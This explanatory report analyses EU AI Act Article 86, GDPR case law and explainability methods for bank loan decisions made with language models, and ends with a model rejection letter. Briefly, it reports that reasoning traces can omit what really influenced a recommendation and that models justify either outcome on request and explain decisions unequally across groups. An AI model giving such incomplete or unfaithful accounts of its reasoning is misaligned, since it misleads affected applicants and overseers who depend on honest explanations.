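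Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it, such as the loan officer, can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" but doesn't specify any. Some researchers have rated SHAP and LIME against these articles.

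### When a language model becomes part of a high-risk system

The Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, so a general-purpose language model isn't high-risk in itself. In a commentary on the Commission's draft classification guidelines, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose, not the company that makes it. An employee who has ChatGPT draft a newsletter is not using a high-risk system, but a bank that has it assess individual borrowers probably is. The creditworthiness entry in Annex III covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to assessments of companies.

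A human check doesn't change the classification because, according to the draft guidelines, a reviewer doesn't alter what the system is for (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The bank couldn't rely on this exemption if its model profiled applicants, because Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk. Using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation is profiling. Kowalski expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

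The same rules can apply to agents. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines treat connected systems as one when each system's output influences the decision. If one agent collects an applicant's payment history and another recommends a decision, the classification covers both. The rules wouldn't cover the airline agent that cancelled the wrong flight, because Annex III doesn't list flight bookings.

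A bank that builds a loan tool on a commercial model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company also takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. If the bank told its loan officers to assess applications with a general-purpose chat assistant, it would be responsible for the technical documentation of the resulting system.

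To write that documentation, the bank needs information from the assistant's original provider. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

If the bank instead builds on a supplier's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes log-probabilities or raw reasoning traces, so the bank would have to negotiate for them.

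### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. A declined loan applicant has to meet four conditions:

- The system is high-risk and listed in Annex III. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, although Annex III lists it. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.
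- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output. The decision doesn't have to be fully automatic, so a loan officer's signature doesn't remove the right. But recital 171, in the Act's preamble, speaks of decisions based "mainly" on the output. A bank might therefore argue that its officer gave the recommendation little weight, which an applicant would find hard to disprove.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the applicant in a similarly significant way. A refused loan very likely qualifies. The GDPR uses almost the same test and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
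- The applicant considers that the decision has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording depends on the applicant's own view, so someone who suspects discrimination doesn't have to prove it before asking for an explanation. The article doesn't specify how well founded the suspicion must be.

National or EU law can restrict the right to an explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide for it. The GDPR is the main law that does, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also provides for an explanation when a creditworthiness assessment for a consumer loan involves automated processing of personal data.

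The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Both concern the deployer's decision, which may depend on more than the model's output. Suppose a bank's model recommended rejecting an applicant because of missed payments, and an officer confirmed the rejection because the applicant's income was also below the bank's minimum. The bank would have to describe the recommendation, the officer's review, the missed payments and the income rule, which an explanation of the model alone would omit.

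Article 86 doesn't specify a method of explanation or how detailed the explanation must be. It neither requires nor excludes attribution scores or reasoning traces.

A court in Sofia has put this question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in two disputes. The first began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the customer argued that the automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court may demand the source code and the algorithm. The dispute is an awkward test case because Annex III doesn't mention billing. The CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the judges dismissed a later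 request in the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible, without interpreting Article 86, because the request lacked sufficient information.

The second dispute, between two insurers, concerns an expert report produced with software. The Sofia court asks whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm behind every calculation. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, describes a problem with either answer. If the expert must give a full account, courts could hardly use proprietary software, since no vendor would disclose that much. If not, the software licence would determine how much the expert can explain.

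### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has consented, but they can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People subject to such decisions can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

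The CJEU interpreted Article 22 broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment about a credit agency, although the word "solely" seems to exclude any decision that a loan officer signs. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. It is less certain whether the judgment also covers a bank's model that advises the bank's own staff.

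Article 86 could have a similar gap. It gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that takes the decision, but if an agency runs the model and sends the bank only a number, the bank may not count as using the system.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score suggesting very good credit. The Austrian authorities ordered it to explain further, but it refused, citing trade secrets.

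A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what the agency had to disclose to the customer. The expert said the agency should provide at least her data, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she needs to understand the reasons for the decision to contest it. For a language model, the equivalent of the formula would be its weights and the calculations in every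 layer, which would be exact but wouldn't help a declined applicant understand the decision.

A simple explanation that misdescribes the process isn't enough either. The agency's account was easy to understand, but it didn't match the assessment that had lost the customer her contract. The words "actually applied" therefore mean that an explanation must be faithful to some degree as well as clear. The judges added that a system's complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain it.

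The ruling prescribes no technique, but it suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payments. The Vienna court had also asked whether the agency must disclose how much each input variable influenced the rating, which would come close to a list of attribution scores. The CJEU neither required such a list nor ruled it out.

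Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A national law that always puts trade secrets first is incompatible with the GDPR.

### Whether the Article 86 right can already be used

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 11 to 14, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

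Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment left it unchanged. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended provision on dates, says that everything without its own date applies from 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes the general date still stands. On this reading, people have had the right in Article 86 since August.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no loan system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 when they changed the Act's other dates but did not.

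The bank may have a stronger argument in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system enters the market or service before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this would suspend Article 86 for every system in use today until December 2027, and after that until the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment's preamble offers the applicant some support, because it describes this grace period mainly as a way to give providers more time.

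If the literal reading is correct, a bank that replaces its language model after December 2027 will need to know whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.

As of early December 2026, the question appears to be open. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the August 2026 date without discussing the dependence on Chapter III. Kowalski's overview and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describe the duties that took effect that month but don't mention Article 86. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither of the Bulgarian cases could succeed under Article 86 yet. The Sofia court has asked whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that don't yet apply, but it asked before the amendment, so the answer may not settle what the new dates mean.

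A rejected loan applicant can invoke the GDPR if the decision was automated or if the bank relied heavily on an outside agency's credit score. If a loan officer genuinely reviewed the application, the applicant may have to use consumer credit law or persuade a court that Article 86 of the AI Act already applies.

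## Whether scores or traces can meet the legal duties

Górski (2026) complains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that people often rely on explanation techniques as their only argument for compliance. This makes compliance look easy, since someone could argue that the law requires a meaningful explanation and SHAP explains the model's output, so SHAP satisfies the law.

### Why SHAP alone is not enough

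The argument starts from the claim that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable, which *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls a "persistent myth". Article 86 concerns the bank's decision and the GDPR concerns the use of a person's data, and neither simply requires an explanation of a model's output.

SHAP also explains less than people tend to assume. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would give the first patient a higher risk at 53. This can be wrong, because changing the patient's age can also change the scores of the other features. In one of the paper's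 cases, the SHAP values for age rose with age while the patient's predicted risk fell. A loan officer could misread the score for income in the same way.

Attribution scores would not meet the legal duty on their own, even if they were calculated and read correctly. Suppose the bank sends the loan applicant the Shapley values for the three sentences, which are 3 for each of the two reports of missed payments and 2 for renting. She still doesn't know whether anyone checked the recommendation, whether the bank also applied a rule of its own, or what she could dispute. She has a right to an explanation of the decision, and the scores explain only a number used in the procedure. However, an honest account of the model's role needs evidence about which inputs mattered, and attribution scores can be part of that evidence.

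### A compliance score for ten methods

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ask which methods have the properties that an explanation under the Act would need. They worked in three steps:

1. A lawyer on the team read the articles and decided which properties each one requires. For Article 86, an explanation should credit only features that mattered, miss none that did, stay similar for similar cases and be short. It should also, to some extent, resist manipulation.
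2. The team gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 for each property, based on published research. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers then changed every one of them.
3. A formula combined the marks into one total per method and article.

The formula first computes a value for each of three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\, m_s/5}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

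Here $m_s$ is the mark for property $s$. The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 if the article requires the property, 0.75 if the property is preferable, and 0.5 if the article requires it only in part. The total is the average of the three categories. A method that explains only general behaviour gets no total for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions.

For Article 86, SHAP has marks of 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for brevity, which gives a total of (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60)/3 = 0.80. The table compares it with LIME and three other methods. The paper gives the three highest totals, and the other two can be calculated from its marks.

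| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Total for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules fitted with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME has the lowest total of the qualifying methods. It scores 1 for stability, the lowest possible mark, as do four other methods. SHAP also leads for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76.

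Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods held when they changed the weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks, which matter more. SHAP's two marks of 5 are for exact Shapley values. Only approximations can be computed for a long prompt, and the researchers note that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful. If both marks were 3, SHAP's total would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

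Two other ratings look too high. The paper gives SHAP a 4 for stability because its scores are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but it defines stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs. SHAP also gets a 4 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues hid a classifier's racial bias from SHAP's explanations.

The study didn't test any method on a language model. It marks each method as a whole, so SHAP gets the same 3 for brevity whether it scores three sentences or 2,000 tokens. Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating a total as proof of compliance. The totals are more useful for helping engineers shortlist methods, and SHAP's lead over LIME on faithfulness is a reasonable starting point.

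### Unstable rankings as a foreseeable risk

Caraker and colleagues proved that rankings of overlapping features can change when a model is retrained. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers about foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The researchers argue that unstable rankings are such a circumstance, and that a provider that doesn't disclose them may therefore be breaking the law. They label this as their own interpretation, which no authority has reviewed.

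A duty to disclose that a ranking is unstable seems plausible where someone relies on the ranking. If a lender gives income as the main reason for a rejection, but the debt ratio would have ranked first under an equally good model, the applicant may work on the wrong problem. An unstable ranking that nobody uses doesn't put anyone's rights at risk, so the duty would depend on how the provider expects deployers to use the scores. Disclosure takes little effort, and a careful provider would disclose the instability either way.

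They also recommend that deployers average any attribution used in customer-facing decisions over at least 25 models. This advice is harder to accept, because only one of those models assessed the applicant. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which suggests that the deployer should use that model's own scores.

### The same argument for reasoning traces

A reasoning trace may seem to fit the law better than scores do, because it gives reasons in ordinary prose that an applicant can answer. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) argues that legal explanations should take the form of arguments, because people can contest an argument and new facts can defeat it. If a trace cites missed payments as evidence of a high risk of default, the applicant can reply that her previous lender recorded the payments wrongly.

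But the trace, like SHAP, concerns the model's recommendation, not the bank's decision. It may also omit things that influenced the recommendation, as the hint experiments showed, and an applicant can't contest a reason she never sees. A bank that copied the trace into its reply would be vouching for an account it hadn't checked.

A justification that the model writes on request is even weaker evidence. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each prompt stated a decision and asked the model only to explain it. Veldanda then asked the models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, and they did. If a model can justify either outcome, a convincing justification is no evidence of how anyone reached the decision.

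The study mainly tested whether models explain the same decision equally well to different groups. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic signal, such as the person's name. Across the 400 pairs, the two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. The average difference was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

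These differences don't by themselves show that the models disadvantaged any group. The study's most striking statistics, with p-values below $10^{-62}$, test the size of the differences regardless of direction. A size can't be negative, so any variation between two texts counts as a disparity, even if it is unrelated to the person's group. The study describes no comparison between two people from the same group, which would have shown how much the texts vary when the group stays the same.

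The results that take direction into account are more informative and much weaker:

- Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men on average, and gave 1.25 more distinct reasons.
- Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. This result comes from 40 pairs based on only eight scenarios.
- Explanations for racial minorities and for older people showed no significant difference in either respect.

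Of the 25 comparisons of this kind in the paper, four were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about one. The evidence is suggestive, and the question matters because a person given fewer reasons has less to contest. Veldanda also instructed two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision with equal care. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

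Veldanda sees a possible conflict with Article 13, but the duty towards applicants is in Article 86. A bank that uses a model to write its rejection letters could test them by changing the applicants' names, if it also compares letters written to people from the same group.

### Reasons that are true and reasons that are useful

Legal scholars disagree about what kind of explanation a person needs. Górski argues for a justification instead of a technical explanation. A court judgment sets out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity. By the same logic, a bank should give reasons that are enough by themselves to justify its decision, and leave attribution scores to its engineers. Górski cites studies in which people were unsure how to interpret such scores, including lawyers who saw texts with the influential passages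 marked.

The comparison with a judge works if a loan officer has examined the application and stands behind the reasons, but less well if the officer only confirmed the model's recommendation. Suppose the applicant's religion had influenced that recommendation. A well-argued letter about missed payments could then justify the rejection and still hide the discrimination. Górski accepts that technical explanations can uncover such discrimination, for example by age. The CJEU's words "actually applied" also suggest that a merely defensible reason is not enough under the GDPR. A justification therefore has to start from true information about what influenced the decision.

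The explanation should also concern the applicant's own case. Górski cites a 2023 judgment by an Amsterdam appeal court that required disclosing only how much each factor counts across all cases. The CJEU's 2025 ruling requires more, because it concerns how one person's data was processed to reach a particular result.

A true reason for a decision can still be useless to the person affected. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes that explanations should help that person understand the decision, contest it and change it. An attribution score can help someone contest a decision by showing which fact is worth checking, but it is a poor guide to getting a different result because it doesn't show how much the facts would have to change.

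Counterfactuals show applicants what change would have altered the decision, but applicants can read too much into them. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000, and she plans to save $5,000 a year. By the time she reaches the target, she is 34 and earns more, so the advice may no longer hold.

Their remedy is an explanation card, a short text stating when the advice holds. In an example based on German credit data, the card advises the applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The advice stays valid as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job may alter the result. The researchers used a decision tree, which makes such limits easy to find. A language model that reads free text has no comparable list of conditions, so a bank can only test selected versions of the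 application. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misreadings.

### An Article 86 reply to the loan applicant

The bank must first determine which law applies. For consumer credit, Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead of Article 86. The explanation required by the directive must include the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. But other EU law displaces Article 86 only "to the extent that" it provides the same right, so Article 86 arguably still covers anything the directive omits. One letter can satisfy both laws if it covers the system's role, its logic and the main elements of the decision.

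To keep the example within Article 86, suppose the article already applies and the applicant is a sole trader borrowing for her business. Annex III covers her as a natural person, but the directive does not cover her because it protects only consumers.

Suppose also that the bank runs an open model, so it can see the probabilities and the full trace. The trace mentions the missed payments but not that she rents. According to the bank's log, a loan officer confirmed the recommendation 20 seconds after opening it and recorded no other reason. The bank has rerun the model 100 times on each of three versions of the application. The model recommended rejection 90 times for the full text, 55 times without the sentence about renting, and twice without the two sentences about missed payments.

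| Source | What the bank can state | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores and new runs | The missed payments influenced the recommendation most, and renting also counted against her | That she would otherwise have received the loan |
| Reasoning trace | The model wrote that missed payments suggest a high risk | That nothing else influenced the recommendation |
| Log | What text the model received, what it recommended, and when the officer confirmed it | Why the model recommended rejection |
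| The bank's own procedure | The model recommends, and an officer decides and may overrule it | That this officer gave the application independent thought |

A reply that stays within this evidence might read:

> An AI system assessed your application and recommended that we reject it. A loan officer made the final decision and followed the recommendation without recording any further reason. Your two missed payments last year influenced the recommendation most. Renting your home also counted against you. We tested the system again 100 times on your application, and it recommended rejection 90 times. It did so 55 times when we removed the information about renting, and 2 times when we removed the missed payments. If any of this information is wrong, please tell us, and an officer will look at your application again.

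The letter treats the missed payments as one fact, although they appear in two sentences with separate scores. It mentions renting, which the applicant could not have learned from the trace and may want to dispute. It also discloses that the same application gets a different recommendation about one time in ten, so she could reasonably ask why the bank relied on a single run.

Several simpler statements would go beyond the evidence:

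- "You would have received the loan if you had paid on time." The tests removed the missed payments from the text but didn't add that she had paid on time. Without them, the model might have asked for her payment history, and the officer could still have refused.
- "The missed payments account for 75% of the decision." This figure comes from the Shapley values, 6 out of 8. It is a share of the rise in log-odds over an empty application, and another baseline could change it.
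- "Renting played no part." This follows the trace, but the test results contradict it.
- "An officer carefully reviewed your application." The log shows 20 seconds, which suggests the opposite.
- "Your religion had no influence." Neither the trace's silence nor the three scores can establish this. The bank would need paired tests in which only signs of religion change.

### When the bank uses a closed model

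A bank that uses a commercial model may receive only the answer, without probabilities or the full trace. It could still send almost the same letter, because the figures in it come from counting answers. Large effects can be detected in few runs. With 20 runs per version, the bank would expect about 18 rejections for the full application and probably none for the version without the missed payments.

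Small effects are harder to detect. The bank would need nearly 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a sentence raises the rejection rate from 85% to 90%. It should therefore write that it found no other large influence among those it tested, not that there was none.

The bank also can't report the model's reasoning. If the provider supplies a summary of the trace, the bank can use it only as a lead for further tests.

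If an agent collected the applicant's records, the bank can log which sources the agent consulted, because the searches run on the bank's own software. Ranking those sources is less reliable. In Anbalagan and colleagues' method, half of each source's score depends on the text the agent writes between searches. When there is no such text, the method bases 80% of the score on the source's similarity to the final answer and 20% on how directly the source led to that answer. The second part is then the same for every source, so only similarity affects the ranking.

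The bank can ask its supplier for help. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply explanation cards under Article 13, which deployers would use to write their replies under Article 86. This works better for a finished loan tool than for a general-purpose model, because a card has to fit a particular use and the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know the bank's prompts.

Regardless of the contract's terms, the bank should save the exact prompt, settings and model version, and run its tests when it makes the decision. If it waits until the applicant asks, the provider may have withdrawn that version, and tests on its successor would explain the successor's recommendation rather than the one the applicant received.
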